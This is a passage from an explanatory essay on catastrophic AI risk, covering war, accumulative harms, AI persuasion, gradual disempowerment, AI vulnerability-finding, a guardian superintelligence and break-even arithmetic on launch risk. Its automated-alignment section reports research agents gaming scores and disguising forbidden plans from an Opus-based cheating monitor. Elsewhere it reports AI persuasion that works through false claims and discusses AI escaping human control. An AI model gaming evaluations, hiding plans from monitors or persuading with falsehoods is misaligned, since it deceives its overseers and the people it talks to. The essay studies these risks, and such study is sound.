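AI could also make it harder to tell which side is stronger. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they can't count AI in the same way, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. This matters because states that disagree about their relative strength may fail to reach a settlement, as James Fearon argued in a 1995 article that Rendall and colleagues cite. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and war would do each of them damage worth 10. If both think that the first has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 50 from a war and its rival can expect 30, so both would prefer many possible divisions of the 100 to fighting. If each thinks that its own chance is 70%, each expects 60, and no division can satisfy both. A secret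 cyberattack could have the same effect, since a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had disabled some of its weapons.

Most seriously, AI could remove a country's ability to strike back. Some analysts worry that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that nothing could get through. Fearon replies that countries could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

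Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives to retaliate, assuming the searches are independent. Even at 99% for each submarine, the chance is almost 10%, which is a terrible risk to the attacker's own cities. But the searches might not be independent, because a single breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet at once. Rendall and colleagues add that mistaken fears could be dangerous too. A government that wrongly believed its submarines were exposed might fire early in a crisis rather than risk losing them.

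States have sometimes attacked a rival to stop it from becoming too strong. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that AI will cause such a preventive war. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, a strike on data centres might not end a rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. These reasons would be weaker if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. In 1962, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a smaller shift in power than such an AI would bring. The dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could add to the danger.

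AI might also make war less likely. It could give leaders better information, help inspectors monitor arms-control agreements, and correct for the anger and wishful thinking that distort human judgement. Some writers hope it could help states make binding promises, or produce enough wealth to ease conflicts over resources. These benefits seem most plausible where people have time to check the AI's advice, as when analysts spend months assessing a rival's army. They are less plausible in a crisis that lasts minutes, when leaders can't check the advice for confident mistakes. AI systems also learn from human data and may pick up the biases of the states that build them.

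Rendall and colleagues conclude that the overall effect of very advanced AI on international relations is very hard to predict, which seems right. There is a stronger case that rushing AI into nuclear forces would be dangerous, because that case depends on existing pressures rather than guesses about what a superintelligence could do.

### Harms that add up

AI can also raise the risk of catastrophe without providing a weapon or starting a war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that may not be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could lead them to use or invent terrible weapons.

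Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote in 2022, before chatbots became popular, mainly about the AI that chooses what people see on social media. Such systems favour posts that provoke anger, which can make voters more divided, politicians less willing to compromise and laws harder to pass. In the next pandemic, false stories could persuade people to refuse masks and vaccines, as some did during COVID-19. AI surveillance could also help a repressive government stay in power permanently. These connections are plausible, but their strength is hard to judge. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so their work doesn't show that AI raises the total risk.

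Kasirzadeh's accumulative account of existential risk goes further, because the harms in it make one another worse. She illustrates it with an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and propaganda have destroyed much of the public's trust, and homes are full of easily hacked connected devices.

The catastrophe begins with an AI-driven cyberattack that cuts off electricity on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI trading had already made unstable. People riot, and because they no longer trust the news or their governments, officials struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail in conditions they weren't built for. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, regional conflicts turn into larger wars, and civilisation never recovers.

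People could interrupt this chain at almost every link. Grid operators could cut off the damaged part of the network and run power stations by hand. Stock exchanges already stop trading when prices fall too quickly. Hospitals can keep generators and paper records, and governments can agree in advance how to share food and equipment. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Acting early in the chain would probably work best, because later responses depend on trust and cooperation that the crisis is destroying.

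A long chain of events like this one is unlikely if its steps are independent. If an attack has happened and each of five further steps has a 30% chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the last step is about 0.24%. But the accumulative argument is that years of smaller harms make every step more likely. If the chance at each step doubles to 60%, the chance of reaching the last is almost 8%, about 32 times higher. These figures are invented, but they show how harms that look manageable one at a time could matter a great deal together.

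Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, which is a reason to doubt that a collapse of this kind would be permanent. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly disruption can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be irreversible. The accumulative account therefore explains how a global disaster could start more convincingly than it explains why people could never rebuild afterwards.

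### Persuasion by AI

Social division and manipulation play a large part in these accounts, so it matters how well AI can change people's minds. The most thorough test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

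The AI models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 persuaders. The strongest human group in that experiment was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI models beat them by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, the AI models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

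The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write and how fast. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them and still trailed it by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

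Worryingly, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to. The accuracy of persuasive AI may therefore depend mostly on the companies that build it and the people who use it, since its audience can't easily tell which claims are false.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

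Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 people for their opinions again. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change somebody's politics for good. Even 1.9 points could matter in a close election, though, and people who talk to the same assistant every day might be exposed to much more persuasion than the participants were. But the participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and a campaign may struggle to get ordinary voters to chat for 14 minutes.

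If rival campaigns use the same few AI models for persuasion, the companies that own the models could influence the result by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden collapse, through many small and individually sensible decisions to replace people with AI.

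Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies and governments serve people. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, but they think it may matter even more that these institutions can't run without people. A café sells coffee that its customers like because the customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Rulers need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even dictators a reason to pay for schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, according to Kulveit and colleagues, that investment helped bring about democracy two generations later.

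AI could break this dependence step by step. Once AI can do a job better and more cheaply than a person, even employers who would rather keep their staff have to switch or lose business to firms that use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will probably first face competition from other people who use AI assistants, and only later from AI agents working alone. Wages, which have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, become a smaller part of the economy. Governments then collect less tax from workers and more from companies that profit from AI, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. These companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which leads to more automation. People might still vote, but they would have little leverage if politicians ignored the result.

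Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of the outcome. In the mild one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have little say over what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Early wage gains could be misleading, because in the paper's simplified model wages rise for a while as AI spreads and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

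They expect something similar to happen to culture. The spread of harmful ideologies has usually been limited because a community that ruins itself by following one stops spreading it. AI systems could keep spreading ideas that harm people, and those ideas would not depend on human communities to survive. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data for later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

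Kulveit and colleagues respond to the common objection that people found new jobs when earlier machines destroyed old ones. They argue that those machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI might be able to do the new jobs as well. If they are right, the history of earlier machines is a poor guide to wages. History may still be a useful guide to politics, because some countries already get most of their revenue from oil rather than from their citizens' work. Several oil-rich monarchies allow their citizens little political power, which fits the argument, but many also pay for generous public services. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. These examples suggest that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, although all these countries still need people to run their economies and armies.

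Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks the feedback in their scenarios only makes things worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that in reality, people who saw their jobs and rights disappearing would organise, vote and protest, and some would succeed. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people can still decide not to walk through.

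Hundreds of millions of people are unlikely to lose their livelihoods quietly, which is a serious weakness in any prediction of a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to fail, because the companies that gain from AI would also gain influence over the governments and media that people would use to resist. Resistance might not make the transition safe either. Jedlička expects that merely anticipating very advanced AI could cause major social conflict, and some of that conflict could be violent.

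How bad the outcome is depends on whether people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way to regain it. People already delegate many decisions to banks, doctors and officials, which is usually harmless because people can change the rules or take back the authority. Delegating work to AI can also be harmless as long as people keep the power to undo it.

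The first step, in which firms replace workers, is probably the hardest to stop, because a firm or country that refuses may lose out to others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore focuses on later steps, in how society introduces AI and supports people who lose their work. Taxes on AI profits could fund an income for everyone, or the public could own a share of the companies. Both would protect people from poverty, but a government could threaten to stop the payments. To keep real influence, citizens would need legal rights and control over the police, the army and the AI systems that run public services. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for this. If their account is right, such protections will be easiest to win while governments still need their citizens' work.

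## How AI could protect people from other dangers

Many of the abilities that make AI dangerous could also protect people. A model that can break into a company's network can show the company which security flaws to fix, and software that designs proteins can help design medicines. By late 2026, AI systems had found thousands of real software flaws and helped people fix many of them, but they had no comparable record against pandemics or war, where most of the claimed benefits were still proposals.

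### Finding software flaws

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner doesn't want. Most modern software contains open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, so one flaw in that code can expose thousands of products.

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and fix such flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 worth of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Systems earned points for proving a flaw was real with an input that crashed the program, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that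 the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. These totals combine all seven systems, so they overstate what any one system could do.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the AI systems' code and the contest records. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but their findings are not especially flattering. Fuzzing, a basic older method that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws under ideal conditions. The AI systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, mostly because language models could understand the code and write inputs in complicated formats.

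The patches were less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues gave two simple AI agents proof of each flaw, human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, although all of these had passed the automatic tests. Some patches stopped the crash but left its cause in place, and a few introduced new bugs. Among five of the finalists, the share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100%.

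The finalists' systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, through a follow-up scheme with prizes. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take an interest. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them.

AI companies report much larger numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model also flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4%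 were serious ones. Anthropic sells the model and published these figures itself, but the outside checks make them hard to dismiss.

### The delay before a fix

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the owners of the affected machines install a fix. For open-source software, somebody has to confirm the flaw and report it to the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers then write and publish a patch. Every organisation that uses the program has to work out where it runs, test the patch and install it.

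By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 14%. This probably understates their progress, because they normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and they fix some flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. OpenSSL, whose code encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets up to 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Its engineers had to investigate every vulnerability report they received over the past year, though only about one in ten led to a published flaw.

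The later steps can take even longer. Tuskira, a security company, estimates that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and the installation of a fix (Help Net Security, *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, 2026). A US official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that patching software in healthcare takes 491 days on average.

Attackers may need only hours to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview did this with flaws in Firefox and Windows, at a cost of about $2,000 each. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a machine without the patch can become an easier target. A search that finds a thousand flaws could therefore make some people less safe for months, until they install the patches.

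Organisations that control their own code can close this gap faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for a single release of its Firefox browser. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams expects about 66,000 published flaws in 2026, far more than it first predicted. But *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the share attackers are likely to use soon has stayed small and steady. Defenders' main difficulty is identifying these urgent flaws in time.

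### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures it by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment that would give an attacker a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If a company spends $3 million on security and an attacker can expect to break in for $1 million, the ratio is 3. The ratio can change when both sides invest more, even if neither gets ahead of the other.

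Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is almost useless because attackers can go round it, so doubling its length to complete it much more than doubles the protection. They expect many conflicts to follow this pattern, which they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. While both sides have few resources, more investment mainly helps the attacker find gaps, but it helps the defender once the defender can cover nearly everything. They think this might apply to defence against swarms of drones but probably not to missile defence.

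*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) applies the idea of a balance between attack and defense to software. Better tools for finding software flaws help attackers at first, because they find flaws that defenders have missed. Eventually defenders find every flaw, and attackers have nothing left to exploit.

A simple hypothetical model shows why delays in patching matter so much. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw. If defenders fix a share q of the flaws they find before an attack, attackers can use 100 × p × (1 − qp) flaws on average.

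| Share fixed in time (q) | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 27.5 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

In this model, as search tools improve, the number of usable flaws rises and then falls if defenders patch instantly, which matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction. This fall, which favours defence, happens only if defenders fix more than half of their discoveries before attackers strike. In the first months of Anthropic's project, maintainers fixed well under half, though most of the flaws were still secret, which gave some protection.

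The model assumes that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently, but they may not if they use similar AI. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Attackers with those tools would presumably find many of the same flaws. That would do little harm where defenders patch quickly, since they would already have fixed the flaws, but it would be dangerous where they patch slowly.

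*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the hopeful half of the pattern depends on defenders investing. A small hospital with old equipment may never reach the point at which more AI helps it. But defenders can respond to a new threat in ways that a simple model leaves out. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of accurate long-range rifles, which made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance. Predicting a large rise in assassinations would have been a mistake, because bodyguards could change their methods too.

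### Outbreaks and medicines

Early warning is valuable in an epidemic because infections grow exponentially. If they double every five days, a warning thirty days earlier reaches officials when there are one sixty-fourth as many cases. AI's record at giving such warnings is mixed. BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports and other data, says it alerted its clients to unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. ProMED, a reporting network with human editors, had posted a warning the day before. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from web searches, at one point in the 2012–13 season estimated more than double the actual number of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

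A more ambitious proposal is to sequence the genetic material in sewage continuously and use AI to look for unfamiliar viruses. This might reveal an engineered virus before many people felt ill, but nobody has shown that it would work on a global scale, and an early warning would do little good if officials ignored it.

AI has done better at designing molecules. In 2025, a team that included the Nobel laureate David Baker reported that proteins it had designed with AI protected mice from lethal snake toxins. But a medicine for people also needs clinical trials, factories and a way to reach patients, which usually take much longer than the design. Moderna settled on its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it eleven months later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. To make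 a large difference, AI would have to speed up testing and production, or help scientists prepare vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance.

Biology may also lack the turning point that Garfinkel and Dafoe expect in software. A program has a limited number of flaws, and a patch usually removes one for good. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biological attack is already easier than defence and that AI may widen the gap. Even without a cure, however, clean air, good masks and quick isolation of patients can slow many airborne diseases, including new ones.

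### Forecasts and arms agreements

Better forecasts could help governments prepare for many kinds of disaster. AI already forecasts the weather well. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their GraphCast model beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures they tested. A weather model can learn from decades of daily records, and researchers can soon check each forecast against the actual weather.

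Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to test. Suppose one AI system puts the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1% and another puts it at 2%. The chance of twenty years without a nuclear war is 82% if the first is right and 67% if the second is right. People would therefore learn very little about which system to trust from twenty years without one. AI could still be useful for narrower questions, such as whether an army is moving fuel towards a border, because analysts can check the answers.

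Rendall and colleagues say only that AI might help monitor arms-control agreements. This is plausible, since software can already pick out vehicles and buildings in satellite images, but even an accurate program would raise many false alarms when searching for something rare. If it examined 100,000 sites and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones, inspectors would have about 1,000 false leads to check, perhaps to find a single secret weapons plant. They would also need permission to visit. And a government might not want to make its mobile missile launchers easier to see, because a program that counts them for a treaty could help an enemy target them in a war.

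### Using AI to make AI safer

AI might also reduce the danger from AI itself by helping with alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

The agents tried to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests, and the agent used the score to choose its next idea. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules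 barred them from copying answers from a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues scored each test by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the training closed. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one test. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third scores about 25%, while one that makes no improvement on the third scores zero.

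For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on an extra test that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. However, the gains were often partial. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so a developer could afford to try far more ideas with agents.

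In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, so it is only weak evidence of the model's overall safety.

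Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The model that checked for cheating was also Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher if it shared the agents' blind spots.

The study shows that AI can already speed up work on faults that people know how to measure. Much alignment research has no reliable score, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating it could go wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident that the next system is safe when it isn't. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that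 is hard to score, such as learning how to supervise systems more capable than people.

### Developing protection first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. He calls this differential technological development. Even if people will eventually invent everything, the order of invention affects the danger along the way. For example, a vaccine can protect far more people if it is developed before a pandemic than after it.

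In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to build protective technologies faster, such as air filtering and secure software, and prefers those that don't put a central authority in charge.

Both ideas are difficult to carry out because the same AI model can often be used for offence and defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for detecting software flaws may also help attackers find and use them. In DARPA's contest, a system proved that a flaw was real by making the program crash, and an attacker might begin the same way. Developers therefore can't always build the defensive ability without the offensive one.

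A developer can still choose who gets the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The partners had exclusive access for about two months, from the start of the project in April 2026 until June, when the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse. Tuskira estimates that a fix takes longer than that to reach users. If the safeguards work, defenders have more time, but only until somebody else releases a similar model without them.

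Another objection is that a defensive technology can make war more likely. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1* points to missile defences, which weaken deterrence and can make rivals fear a first strike. The essay concludes that peace depends more on diplomacy than on inventions, but it considers some defensive acceleration in AI and biotechnology very promising. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) takes a more practical view of cybersecurity, in which the aim is to push the balance towards defence, whichever side has the advantage now.

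Defensive acceleration makes most sense for technologies that attackers can't easily misuse. Installing patches faster is a good example, since it gives attackers less time to exploit flaws and no new weapon. The US government moved in this direction in July 2026 with Gold Eagle, a programme meant to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs. Air filters and offline backups of important data are also hard to misuse.

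### A superintelligent guardian

Some people hope that a superintelligence will protect humanity from every other danger. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a limited version of this in 2012. His "AI Nanny" would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, watch the world for dangerous technologies, and eventually give up its power.

In principle, a guardian could do much more than separate tools could. It could patch every computer as soon as it found a flaw, detect an engineered virus after the first few infections, and enforce agreements between countries that don't trust each other. It might also stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. If it worked, it could end several state risks at once, because the arsenals and laboratories that create them could no longer cause a catastrophe.

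However, a guardian can't protect people from mistakes in its own construction. Its builders would first have to solve the alignment problem for a system far more powerful than any they had tested. The undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe would be especially dangerous in a guardian, because people might discover them only after it had become too strong to correct.

Even a guardian AI that worked as intended would concentrate enormous power. To stop a small group from making a virus anywhere in the world, it would need the power to intervene and the same constant surveillance that controlling all AI development would require. Whoever instructed it could use these abilities against political opponents. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace today's system of independent countries with a hierarchy under its own control.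 If the superintelligence escaped human control, it could end up at the top of that hierarchy.

If people can overrule a guardian AI, a dictator who seizes that authority can misuse it, but if they can't, any error in the AI's goals may be permanent. It is hard to avoid both dangers. Several governments could share the authority so that none could give orders alone, but they might fail to agree in an emergency, and sharing it would offer no protection if the AI stopped obeying.

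AI systems with limited powers could protect people with less surveillance and control. A system that patches software doesn't need to watch anyone's home, and one that looks for asteroids doesn't need power over people. If each system had a narrow task and people could replace it, a failure would be much less serious. However, these systems would provide incomplete protection, especially against a small group working in secret, which is the danger that makes an AI that monitors everyone appealing.

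## Weighing the added risk against the protection

AI might eventually protect people from many other dangers, but only if they survive building it. The risk and the protection are hard to compare because most of the danger from a superintelligence comes at once, as a step risk, while the protection builds up year by year as AI reduces state risks such as nuclear war. A short calculation shows how many years of protection would make up for the initial danger.

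### The break-even condition

Let p be the chance that building advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. Let r be the yearly background risk without AI, r′ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and T the number of years that people care about. If the yearly risks stay constant, humanity's chance of getting through T years without AI is e<sup>−rT</sup>. With AI, humanity has to survive the launch, which has a probability of 1 − p, and then T years at the new rate, so its chance is (1 − p)e<sup>−r′T</sup>. AI lowers the total risk only if the second chance is higher than the first, which means that

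p < 1 − e<sup>−(r − r′)T</sup>

When the risks are small, the right-hand side is close to (r − r′)T, so the break-even time is roughly p divided by the yearly reduction in risk. If AI carries a 2% risk at launch and then lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, it takes about 20 years to offset the launch risk.

AI might also fail to lower the yearly risk. The new rate r′ includes any state risk that AI creates, such as the risk that terrorists use it to design a virus. If AI adds more yearly risk than it removes, it raises the total risk over every horizon, even if the launch is perfectly safe.

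### Ord's estimates

The best-known figures to put into the formula come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with unaligned AI the largest part at 1 in 10. He gives 1 in 30 each to engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers from technology, and 1 in 50 to other human-made dangers. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage get 1 in 1,000 each. All natural risks together come to about 1 in 10,000. These figures are his own judgements, and he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

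Ord's estimates for every risk except AI add up to about 9% over the century. Working backwards from his total of 1 in 6 gives a lower figure of about 7.4%, because he rounded his estimates. The yearly background risk is therefore between 0.077% and 0.094%. Even an AI that removed all of this risk would prevent at most 9 percentage points of it in a century, slightly less than the 10 points it adds. It would break even after about 112 years at the higher background figure and 137 years at the lower one. Ord does not give these break-even times, which are simple arithmetic on his figures.

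The result depends heavily on the launch risk and on how much protection AI provides. The table shows the break-even time in years if the background risk is 9% a century.

| Launch risk (p) | AI removes all background risk | AI removes half | AI removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 21 | 107 |
| 5% | 54 | 109 | 544 |
| 10% | 112 | 223 | 1,117 |
| 20% | 237 | 473 | 2,366 |

A launch risk of 1% would be well worth taking if the protection were good, but a risk of 20% would take centuries to offset. The right-hand column is probably the most realistic for AI that only patches software and helps to design vaccines. But such AI might have a much lower launch risk than a superintelligence, so it could still be worth building.

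Ord's 1 in 10 may be too low a value for p. It is the chance of a catastrophe from AI within the century, which takes into account that nobody may build a superintelligence by then. If the chance of somebody building one were 50%, the risk from building it would be 20%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also points out that Ord assumed people would put serious effort into making AI safe. It gives a guess of about 50% for the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022, when little of that work existed, would have caused a catastrophe.

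The background figure may be too high for this purpose, because most of it comes from technologies that don't exist yet and that AI could help create. If half of the risk from engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies would arise only with AI's help, a world without AI would face a background risk of about 5.7% a century instead of 9%, and the break-even time would rise from 112 years to about 180.

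But these future technologies are also the best reason to want a superintelligence early. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats them as further step risks, which people may have to face one after another. An aligned superintelligence that came first could guide people through the other risks, whereas if synthetic biology becomes dangerous first, people have to get through that danger without its help and then face AI as well. The same paper finds that natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change are too unlikely to justify hurrying.

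A horizon of one century is also fairly arbitrary. If the background risk never fell, a catastrophe would eventually destroy humanity, so almost any gamble that could end that risk for good would be better than never gambling. But people who accept this argument could still wait to build AI until it is safer, as long as waiting isn't too dangerous.

### When another year's wait pays

A year's delay exposes people to one more year of background risk, and it gives researchers one more year to make AI safer. If developers launch AI after t years, humanity's chance of getting through the whole period is e<sup>−rt</sup>(1 − p(t))e<sup>−r′(T − t)</sup>, where p(t) is the launch risk at that time. Differentiating the logarithm of this expression shows that waiting a little longer raises the chance as long as p is falling by more than

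(1 − p)(r − r′) per year

The horizon T no longer appears, so people who disagree about how far ahead to look can still agree about whether to wait another year.

If we take Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI and assume perfect protection afterwards, delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least 0.07 to 0.085 percentage points a year. Ten years of research would only have to lower the risk from 10% to about 9.1% to justify the wait. This is a strong argument for delay, because it would be surprising if a decade of work achieved so little.

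*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that alignment research lowers the risk by about 1 percentage point a year, which would take it from 50% to almost nothing in fifty years. That rate is at least ten times the bar, but by the paper's own account the estimate is little more than a guess. Progress could slow once researchers have solved the easier problems, or speed up as more people join the field. Research also becomes more useful as the first superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can study models that resemble it.

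The rule assumes that delay lowers the risk. If a pause only moves development to a more careless company or country, p might rise, and then no background risk is low enough to justify waiting. The rule therefore applies to a single developer with no rivals, and companies and governments that have rivals are in a much harder position.

### If only people alive today count

Someone deciding when to build AI might also consider ordinary deaths, which net risk leaves out. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths.

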